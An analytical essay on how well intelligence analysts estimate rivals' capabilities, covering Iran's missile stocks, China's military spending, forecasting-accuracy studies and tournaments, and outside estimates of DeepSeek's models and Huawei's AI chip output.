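Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The Soufan Center's *Iran’s Missile and Drone Arsenal Remains Potent* (2026) notes that American and Israeli analysts seem to have used different criteria for damage. A launcher behind a blocked tunnel entrance, for example, is intact but can't fire. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth used another measure when he said that missile attacks had dropped by 90 percent. American officials thought that Iran was deliberately firing slowly to save missiles, so the drop in launches was poor evidence of how many it had left.

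In June, Trump claimed to know "almost to the number" how many missiles and drones Iran still had, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Only 21% of Iran's missile capacity left, Donald Trump says*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports that five months later the high and low ends of the US intelligence estimate were 1,000 missiles apart, and that officials told the Wall Street Journal they had low confidence even in that range. The latest round-up, Gulf News' *Has Iran’s surviving missile arsenal changed Trump’s war calculations?*, from late November, repeats these figures and gives no newer estimate.

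The published numbers can at least be checked against each other. *Iran producing 50 ballistic missiles monthly, has stockpile of 1,700 missiles* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Economics estimate that Iran had fired at least 2,200 ballistic missiles since February. If Iran began with 2,500, as Israel estimated, and built 50 a month for eight and a half months, it would have 2,500 − 2,200 + 425 = 725 left, even if the bombing destroyed none. To have 1,700 left, it must have started with about 3,500, or about 5,200 if the bombing also destroyed a third of the original stock.

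This calculation is rough, because the 2,500 probably excludes short-range missiles, the 2,200 probably includes them, and production may have been faster or slower earlier in the year. But it suggests that the pre-war arsenal, counting all ranges, was well above 2,500. It also casts doubt on a common reading of the November estimate. In Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*, Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, takes even 1,500 missiles to mean that Iran has replenished more than half its stock, but many of those missiles may have survived the strikes.

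### Why underground stocks are hard to count

Unlike a Soviet missile in its silo, an Iranian missile can be stored in a tunnel with dozens of others and leave on a truck. A satellite can photograph the tunnel's entrance, but the entrance looks the same whether there are ten missiles inside or a hundred. The Soufan Center mentions a base near Yazd that extends more than 1,500 feet into a granite mountain.

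Bombing adds to the uncertainty. American commanders had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia, so at many sites they tried to seal the entrances instead of destroying what was inside. A CNN investigation found that strikes had hit 77 percent of the visible entrances, yet activity there soon resumed. By May, intelligence analysts assessed that Iran had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile sites, although that figure included sites that were only partly working.

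That may explain why the estimate of surviving missiles rose between March and May. In March, analysts were sure only that a third of the arsenal had been destroyed. They thought bombs had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third. If Iranian crews later dug out most of the missiles in that second group, roughly two-thirds of the arsenal had survived all along, and the two estimates are nearly consistent.

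Iran also used decoy launchers and has several missile manufacturers. Before the war it stored finished components underground, which workers can assemble into missiles without a factory that a satellite would notice. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* that such estimates "can be extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". FDD suspects that the Iranian government doesn't have a complete count either.

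### What China spends on its military

Estimates of China's military spending differ by a factor of three, although nearly all of them start from the same official budget. The main estimates below are for 2024, except the last, which is for 2022.

| Estimator | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chinese government | $231 billion |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | $314 billion |
| Pentagon, report of December 2024 | $330–450 billion |
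| Pentagon, report of December 2025 | $304–377 billion |
| Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham | About $470 billion |
| Mackenzie Eaglen, American Enterprise Institute | $711 billion |

SIPRI adds items that Chinese officials leave out of the published budget, such as the paramilitary People's Armed Police, the coast guard, military research and some payments to former soldiers. The records are partial, so each addition requires judgement. In 2021 SIPRI's researchers revised their method and cut their estimate for 2019 from $261 billion to $240 billion. The Pentagon's latest range for 2024 is also lower than the one it published a year earlier.

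The choice of exchange rate makes an even bigger difference. China's official budget for 2024 was 1.67 trillion yuan, or $232 billion at the market rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Because prices are lower in China, a rate based on purchasing power is closer to 3.6 yuan to the dollar, which doubles the figure to about $464 billion. If off-budget items add 40 percent, the total becomes about $650 billion. These two adjustments nearly triple the official figure without using any new information about China's forces.

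The purchasing-power rate reflects the prices of haircuts and housing as well as engines and computer chips, so it is reasonable for soldiers' pay but much less so for advanced weapons. Chinese officials have reported that about 60 percent of the budget goes on personnel, training and maintenance, and 40 percent on equipment. Applying the market rate to equipment and the purchasing-power rate to the rest gives about $520 billion. This estimate is probably still crude, because Chinese shipyards build warships more cheaply than American shipyards do.

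Chinese military pay poses the same problem for analysts as Soviet conscripts' pay did for the CIA. China has about 2 million active troops. If each costs $20,000 a year and an American soldier costs $100,000, valuing the Chinese troops at the American rate adds $160 billion to the estimate of China's annual military spending. This assumes that a Chinese soldier is worth as much in battle as an American one.

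*Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024), an article by Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham in the Texas National Security Review, examines the highest estimates. It traces the figure of $700 billion to Dan Sullivan, an American senator who used it in 2023. Politicians and journalists then repeated it, and a reader could easily have mistaken the repetitions for independent confirmation. Eaglen, by contrast, made her own calculation, adding off-budget items and adjusting for China's lower prices and wages, and concluded that China spent nearly as much on defense as the United States.

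Fravel and his co-authors object that such comparisons use a broad measure of spending for China and a narrow one for America. If the Chinese total includes items outside the defence budget, the American total should too, such as the nuclear weapons that the Department of Energy pays for. They put comparable American spending at about $1.3 trillion, so China spends a little over a third as much. This criticism seems right, and it matters more than the exact dollar figure for China because people usually want to know the ratio. Counting both countries' spending the same way is the main reason the ratio falls from near equality to about a third.

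These estimates measure different things, so none is correct for every purpose. The burden on China's economy is best measured as a share of GDP, which is only about 1.7 percent by SIPRI's estimate. Adjusting for purchasing power gives a better idea of what the money buys, but it can't show whether the army got what it paid for. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that US intelligence had found Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel. Anyone using the totals in the table to measure military strength would be including the price of that missing fuel.

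## Scored forecasts and experiments on analysts

Historians study the missile gap and the predicted fall of Kyiv because those forecasts failed badly. They rarely write about correct routine forecasts, such as one that a border would stay quiet for a month, so famous cases are poor evidence of how often analysts are wrong. To find out, some researchers have collected large numbers of routine judgements and scored them all.

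### The Brier score

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. The scorer writes 1 if an event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts that from the probability the forecaster gave, and squares the difference. The forecaster's score is the average of these squares. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and anyone who answers 50 percent to every question gets 0.25.

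Suppose an analyst gives each of ten events an 80 percent chance, and six of them happen. Her squared error is 0.04 for each of the six and 0.64 for each of the other four, so her score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. Lower scores are better, and she would have scored 0.25 if she had claimed to know nothing and said 50 percent each time. If she had said 60 percent each time, her calibration would have been perfect and her score 0.24.

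Even then she would have been of little use, because she gave every event the same chance. Suppose a second analyst gives five of the events 80 percent, and four of them happen. He gives the other five 40 percent, and two happen. He is just as well calibrated as the analyst who says 60 percent every time, but he scores 0.20 because he can partly tell the likely events from the unlikely ones. Researchers call this skill discrimination, and they can split any Brier score into three parts:

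Brier score = variability − discrimination + calibration error

Variability depends only on the base rate, the share of events that happened. Here variability is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The first analyst's calibration error adds (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 to the score, and the second analyst's discrimination subtracts 0.04.

### Canadian analysts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored six years of forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts attached numerical probabilities to the forecasts in their internal drafts but left the numbers out of the finished reports. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months.

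The drafts contained 3,881 judgements. About 60 percent were plain forecasts, and the rest were explanations or predictions that depended on some condition. The analysts had assigned no probability to about a sixth of the plain forecasts because words like "could" and "might" were too vague. Two outside experts looked up what had happened, and they agreed on 90 percent of a sample that both coded. The outcome was unclear in about a fifth of cases. After these and a few smaller exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained, about two-thirds of the plain ones.

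The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for giving every event the base rate. When Mandel and Barnes put the vaguely worded forecasts back in and counted each as 50 percent, the score rose only to 0.097. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't.

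When the analysts' probabilities were off, they were mostly too cautious. On average they missed perfect calibration by about 13 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes cut this gap to under 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to 90 and 90 percent to 100. They fitted and tested this correction on the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones. They warn other agencies not to copy it without checking their own records.

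*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study, looked for signs that the analysts had scored well because their questions were easy. It used a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, of which the researchers could code 2,013 by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. They did as well on the key judgements, the conclusions that reports put at the front, as on the other forecasts, which makes it less likely that trivial forecasts inflated the scores. A harder test would be whether the analysts could beat a simple rule such as predicting that nothing will change.

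### Overconfident officials

A much larger study, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), found the opposite bias. It surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners who were attending four defence colleges. In most classes, over 90 percent took part. Participants estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

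Statements that the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.28, the same as the score of the analyst who said 80 percent ten times. Of the officials, 68 percent would have scored better by answering 50 percent every time. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

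Friedman also found a bias towards believing whatever the question suggested. He asked half of one group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110 percent. A government that asks only "Is the rival building a bomb?" may therefore get an estimate that is too high. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but Iraq wanted them for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that the analysts might have done better if they had estimated the chances of both uses together.

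Some of the officials, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), almost entirely because they gave more cautious answers. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but even these officials did worse than they would have by answering 50 percent to every question.

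### How both results can hold

The Canadian analysts and Friedman's officials did very different tasks. The Canadians forecast events in a region they had specialised in and largely chose what to forecast, so they could usually leave out a question they had no idea about, such as whether a minister would resign. Friedman's officials had to answer questions on a wide range of subjects.

Each Canadian forecast also involved several people. An analyst drafted it, a manager reviewed it, and other experts usually commented. The analyst had to defend the forecast and faced personal consequences if it turned out badly wrong. The officials, by contrast, answered a survey quickly and alone, and Friedman describes the results as a measure of intuition. Review can remove a rash estimate of 95 percent before it leaves the office, but groups of like-minded people can also make each other more extreme.

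Base rates and the probability scale may explain some of the Canadian analysts' caution. The analysts could choose only nine values, and the lowest were 0, 10 and 25 percent. If wars of a certain kind break out 2 percent of the time, an analyst who doesn't want to rule one out has to write 10 percent and will look underconfident.

Difficulty probably matters too. In most experiments, people are overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. The Canadian forecasts showed the reverse, with more underconfidence on the harder ones. But those were hard only compared with the rest of the set. Across pairs of harder forecasts in which one event happened and the other didn't, the analysts had given the event that happened a higher probability about 91 percent of the time, far more often than Friedman's officials did.

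So it is plausible that officials are overconfident by instinct and that a careful office corrects or even overcorrects this. But neither study tested the same people both on instinct and after review, and the Canadian office may be unusual. Friedman cites research by Nicholas Miller on 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, which were also heavily reviewed. The judgements were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

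The right remedy depends on which bias an office has. Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to treat the chance as closer to 60 percent than 90. That advice would have made the Canadian forecasts much worse. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* similarly criticizes intelligence agencies' training for warning analysts about overconfidence while almost ignoring underconfidence. Analysts who already hedge too much may respond to this training by hedging more.

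### The forecasting tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, paid university teams to compete at forecasting world events. The most successful, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of members of the public with at least a bachelor's degree. Its researchers randomly assigned most of them to work alone or in teams, with or without training, to measure what teamwork and training each added.

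*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the tournament's first two years, which covered 199 questions. It uses a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so a forecast of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The table groups average scores from the second year by when the forecasters made their predictions.

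| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. It cut forecasting error by about 8 percent for people working alone, and the benefit lasted the whole forecasting year. Working in a team helped more, especially as a question neared its end, because members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning.

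The superforecasters were the best 2 percent from the first year, 60 people whom the researchers put into five teams of twelve. They then pulled further ahead, whereas they would have fallen back towards the average if their success had been luck. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that top performers avoided falling back two years in a row. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) found that the more accurate forecasters in the tournament tended to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

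Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. They were already well ahead in the first week, so frequent updating can't explain their whole lead. It is harder to tell how much of it came from selecting good people and how much from having them work together, because none of the 60 forecast alone after being selected.

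The researchers then combined everyone's forecasts with an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts, and pushed the average towards 0 or 100 percent. The last step makes sense when people have different information. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two analysts with separate pieces of evidence each put it at 70 percent. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had both would put the odds at 49 to 9, or 84 percent. If both analysts had read the same report, 70 percent would be right.

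Even the best methods could fail on a single question. In September 2011 the forecasters estimated the chance of a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best of them started at about 20 percent, roughly the historical rate, and gradually lowered their estimates. One occurred on 11 December, when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored worse on this question than the untrained people working alone.

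### Did amateurs beat analysts with secret access?

The tournament became famous for a different claim, reported by the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius in November 2013, that its top forecasters had performed about 30 percent better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. Many people took this to mean that amateur superforecasters had beaten the professionals.

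The evidence for that is weak. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, explain that the best published comparison covers 139 questions from late 2013 to mid-2014. The company's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded on the same questions. But that method pooled forecasts from ordinary participants as well as superforecasters, and the company has no data on whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst. Fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so his figure may have come from somewhere else.

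The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. Arb's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by a research consultancy, argues that much of the public forecasters' advantage came from the algorithm that combined their forecasts. When they used a prediction market, as the analysts did, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of their forecasts did notably worse. The analysts' market seems to have had little trading, which makes prices less reliable. A commenter on the review added that the analysts chose their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been betting casually on the rouble.

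The market is not a very good substitute for the agencies' written work either. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 forecasts from 41 American intelligence reports and posted them on the analysts' market. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so the researchers asked experienced analysts to judge what probabilities the words implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, replied that it was too early to say whether the market was more accurate than the reports. According to Arb's review, he pointed out that average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on which analyst interpreted the words. The scores therefore partly reflect the analysts' interpretations as well as the accuracy of the reports.

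It seems that well-combined public forecasts can match or beat a thinly traded prediction market of analysts on questions of this kind. This is surprising, given how much the agencies spend on collecting secrets. But secret sources probably help less with predicting the date of a resignation than with counting the missiles in a tunnel.

### A trial of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have mostly tried to improve analysis with structured techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to counter bias. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer devised to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first idea. The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst then treats the hypothesis with the least evidence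 against it as the most likely, even if others have more evidence in their favour.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested this technique on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Most were fairly new, with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day of training in the technique and were told to use it on a problem. The others solved the same problem however they liked.

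The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. The analysts also had twelve facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each was in each tribe. The correct answer was the tribe with 30 percent of the population, which had a 46 percent chance of being his given all the evidence.

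| | Trained in the technique | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered how informative each item was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the answer depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The trained analysts were more thorough in some ways, but no more accurate. The neglect of population shares is a fault in the technique, which has no step for considering them. Suppose 90 percent of a rival's large vehicle plants make tractors and 10 percent make tanks. Armed guards stand outside 80 percent of the tank plants and 20 percent of the tractor plants. An analyst who sees guards will mark them as inconsistent with tractors and lean towards tanks. But out of 100 plants, 18 are guarded tractor plants and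 8 are guarded tank plants, so a guarded plant probably makes tractors.

Dhami and colleagues also found that only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. Most weighed the evidence for and against, as the untrained group did, which is arguably more sensible. The trial therefore tested the technique as analysts use it after half a day's training, rather than as Heuer designed it. British Defence Intelligence also departs from Heuer's method in its manual, where it tells analysts to add up scores for how well the evidence fits.

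With 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an improvement of 20 percentage points. The researchers argue that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. I'm less sure, because the tidy problem came with all four hypotheses already listed, and every untrained analyst identified them. With the Iraqi tubes, just making analysts keep the rockets in mind would have been useful. Still, agencies have taught the technique for years on the assumption that it improves accuracy, and this trial doesn't support that assumption.

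Earlier experiments were even smaller. Dhami and colleagues describe one with 24 people, in which the technique reduced bias among those with no experience of analysis but not among experienced analysts. There is better evidence for other kinds of training, including the tournament's 45-minute course and an interactive video game that reduced several biases for at least two months.

### Estimates that are hard to score

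Most forecasts in these studies concerned the near future. Tournament questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the Canadian forecasts covered about a year at most. A government has to forecast further ahead to estimate whether a rival can double its shell production or keep an army in the field for three years. Good results over three months are only weak evidence of skill over several years, because small errors have more time to add up.

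Scorers also have to leave out vague questions, such as whether an army is well led, and even a precise question can be impossible to score. "Does Iran have more than 2,000 ballistic missiles?" has a definite answer, but outsiders may not learn it for decades.

Delays in learning the right answer affect how analysts learn as well as how researchers score them. Weather forecasters and expert bridge players are well calibrated, probably because they find out quickly and often whether they were right. Someone who estimates missile stocks may retire before the answer is known, so good calibration on elections and ceasefires may not carry over to missiles.

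An average score also gives every question the same weight. About 90 of the 1,514 Canadian forecasts were close to 50 percent or on the wrong side of it, and one of those could matter more than all the rest together. Somewhat reassuringly, the analysts distinguished events that happened from those that didn't as well on the forecasts that mattered most to policymakers as on the others.

Agencies could still score parts of a long estimate. An analyst who thinks a rival's arms industry is running short of machine tools could forecast next quarter's imports, or whether a particular plant will add a shift by spring. If these forecasts keep failing, the larger judgement is probably flawed. If they succeed, the analyst understands the factories, but may still be wrong about how long the soldiers will fight.

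## Outside estimates of what AI developers can do

Outsiders can often check their estimates of AI developers within months, because the companies publish or sell what they build, while a forecast of a rival's missile stock may take decades to check. Outsiders mostly try to estimate how many specialised chips a developer can obtain and how capable its models are. A model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that a developer trains on huge amounts of data. Many of these estimates concern China, to which the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022.

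### The DeepSeek surprise

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. American export controls on advanced chips made such estimates seem reliable, since developers need large numbers of these chips to train the strongest models. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, released a model called R1 and claimed that it matched or beat o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI, on several tests. A week later Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, lost about $590 billion in market value in one day.

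*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, reports that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise at DeepSeek, and argues that the signs were public. Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly tried its chatbot in autumn 2024. Analysts could therefore have known that DeepSeek was a serious developer, but they could not necessarily have predicted R1. The piece also cites a 1,950-square-metre office, but floor space is weak evidence of what a developer can do, just as it was weak evidence of bomber production at the Bison plant in the 1950s.

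The low reported cost alarmed investors most. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model underneath R1, at $5.576 million, while American developers were spending billions of dollars a year. It multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, the further training that turned V3 into R1, and the purchase of the chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chip sales, puts the price of an Nvidia H800 at $25,000–35,000, so the 2,048 H800s used in the final run would have cost $50–70 million to buy. The $5.6 million covered only the chip time for training one model, so it was not comparable with an American company's whole budget.

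SemiAnalysis estimated at the end of January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips and had spent well over $500 million on hardware. In September 2025 DeepSeek's researchers reported in Nature that the extra training for R1 had cost $294,000, not counting the cost of V3. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual yearly fall in prices. He was campaigning for stricter export controls at the time, so he had a reason to play down the achievement.

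A government test that September gave him some support. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or sets of test questions. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. One American model also did similar work for 35 percent less on average, despite DeepSeek's low training costs.

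Outsiders thus erred in both directions. They had put China years behind, and after R1 many concluded that it had caught up for a few million dollars. American missile analysts overcorrected in much the same way after Sputnik. Export controls did limit DeepSeek's chips, but outsiders made the first error because few of them had asked how well its engineers might use the chips they had.

### Counting Huawei's chips

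Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. Estimates of how many it would make in 2025 differed by a factor of four or more.

| Estimate for 2025 | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June | AI chips Huawei can produce | At most 200,000 |
| Bloomberg, September | Finished chips of one model, the 910C | About 300,000 |
| Mizuho Securities, May | Finished chips of three models | 700,000 |
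| Wall Street Journal, spring | Deliveries of two models, the 910B and 910C | Over 800,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, September | Finished chips of the same two models | 805,000 |
| Bloomberg, September | Dies, including dies in stock | Up to 1 million |

A die is a single piece of silicon. A finished chip is a package that combines one or more dies with memory. The 910B has one die and the 910C has two, so comparing a count of dies with a count of chips requires knowing the mix of models. The two Bloomberg figures, 300,000 910Cs and a million dies, come from Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). If Huawei used 600,000 of the dies to make the 910Cs, the other 400,000 could become 910Bs, for a total of 700,000 chips. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports the same total as Mizuho's estimate. The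 three figures may therefore describe the same output, even though they range from 300,000 to a million.

Estimates of computing power also depend on the mix of chips. The investment firm Bernstein expected Huawei to produce 350,000 chips of each model. SemiAnalysis expected 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs, a total only 15 percent higher. But a 910C does about two and a half times as much arithmetic per second as a 910B, so SemiAnalysis's estimate implies nearly 50 percent more computing power.

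Much of the silicon came from outside China. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, describes how Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. Chinese companies also bought 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the dies, mostly from Samsung in South Korea. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between when the United States announced a ban and when it took effect. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a laboratory that took apart a Huawei 910C chip and found components from TSMC, Samsung and another South Korean company, SK Hynix.

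A chip that Huawei delivered in 2025 could therefore contain a die that TSMC had made a year or more earlier. Whether to count that chip as Chinese production in 2025 depends on what the estimate is for. Epoch AI calls the American figure of 200,000 out of step with the others and suggests that it may include only chips made entirely in China. If so, the figure is suited to judging what Chinese factories can do alone, but not how many chips Chinese developers will receive.

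Patel and colleagues thought China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, could make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Memory was the limit, as gun barrels were for the tank plant that had plenty of engines. Each 910C needs eight stacks of memory, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, spread over several years.

### What the officials meant by 200,000

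The American figure of 200,000 chips changed meaning as people repeated it. Investing.com's *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, an export-control official, told Congress this was the most Huawei could make. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, applied the number to all of China's advanced chips, including those for smartphones. That can't be right, because Huawei alone sells tens of millions of phones a year.

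Even Kessler's narrower version is hard to believe as a count of deliveries. Most analysts thought Huawei had shipped at least 400,000 Ascend chips in 2024, so its output would have had to halve. Revenue gives another rough check. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) puts Huawei's 2025 revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion. That works out to $37,500 per chip if Huawei delivered 200,000, far more than Nvidia was charging for the stronger H100. With 800,000 deliveries, the average falls to about $9,400, close to the $8,500 that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese rival, got for its main chip. Some of the revenue may have come from servers and other equipment, but probably not enough to make 200,000 plausible.

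Epoch AI uses the same method, dividing revenue by price, to estimate Nvidia's sales, and it can check the result against figures from the company. Its model gave 4.3 million chips of one generation and 2.5 million of the next, while Nvidia's chief executive said 4 million and 3 million. These errors are small by the standards of most industrial estimates. Epoch has no such check for Huawei. Its figure of 800,000 for 2025 relies heavily on SemiAnalysis's, so the agreement between them is little evidence that either is right.

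The low figure also spread through *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire 2025), a Council on Foreign Relations paper, which reports that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000–300,000 finished chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis's September report gives 805,000 for that year and estimates that Chinese-made memory could support 250,000–300,000 910Cs in 2026. McGuire seems to have reported the 2026 figure as the forecast for 2025. He also describes 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimates, although at least three estimates of 700,000 or more were already public.

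Political pressure pushed these estimates in both directions. In June 2025, a low figure supported the view that export controls were working. In December, the administration approved the sale of a more powerful Nvidia chip to China, partly, McGuire writes, because officials worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. Still, policy views don't predict estimates very well. McGuire and SemiAnalysis both want strict controls, but their figures for 2025 differ by a factor of two.

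### Huawei in 2026

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 because the foreign memory would run out. They wrote that Huawei could not make even a million chips without more of it, but could have made over 5 million with unlimited memory. By the summer of 2026, estimates showed output rising instead. World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Wall Street Journal report, puts 2026 shipments at about 1.5 million, twice the total for 2025. Epoch AI (2026) reaches the same total by adding up the chips made with memory from each source.

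| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, available in China | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign memory | 80,000 |

The forecast for Chinese high-bandwidth memory has been fairly accurate so far. SemiAnalysis expected the memory to support 250,000–300,000 chips, and Epoch now estimates 240,000. The forecast of a decline was wrong mainly because Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory that it could get, an option SemiAnalysis had mentioned but dismissed as unsuitable for the leading models. British officials made a similar mistake in 1939 when they treated Germany's shortages as a limit on its arms output.

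The two matching totals make the 1.5 million figure look more certain than it is. Half of Epoch's figure comes from a press report that Huawei planned to make 750,000 950PRs, and the Wall Street Journal's total appears to include the same plan. Another 230,000 chips depend on an estimate of smuggling that Epoch calls highly speculative. Two Samsung distributors had unusually high revenue, and Epoch's analysts assumed that the excess came from smuggled memory sold at $15 a gigabyte and that 80 percent of that memory went to Huawei.

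Counting chips also exaggerates the growth, because the typical chip is getting weaker. Epoch converts each chip into the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same arithmetic. By that measure, Huawei's output rises by two-thirds, from about 530,000 H100 equivalents in 2025 to 880,000 in 2026, while the number of chips nearly doubles. Huawei's expected revenue of $12 billion, up 60 percent, fits the smaller increase.

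The rival estimates mostly agree on how Huawei's output compares with Nvidia's, the question that matters most for export policy. Huawei is projected to make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, but with less than 4 percent of the total computing power, or 6 percent under Epoch's most generous assumptions. McGuire estimated about 5 percent for 2025, even assuming 800,000 Huawei chips. The ratio depends on the measure used, as it did in rouble and dollar comparisons of Soviet output. Huawei compares somewhat better on memory speed than on arithmetic, but no plausible measure puts it near Nvidia.

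Huawei's statements about itself require the usual caution. According to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report, the company estimates that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, but gives no sales figures. The claim could be true even if Huawei sold very few chips, since Nvidia's chief executive says his company's share of that market has dropped to zero. Unflattering admissions are more informative. At its September conference, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters, but also conceded that supply could not keep up with demand, as Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

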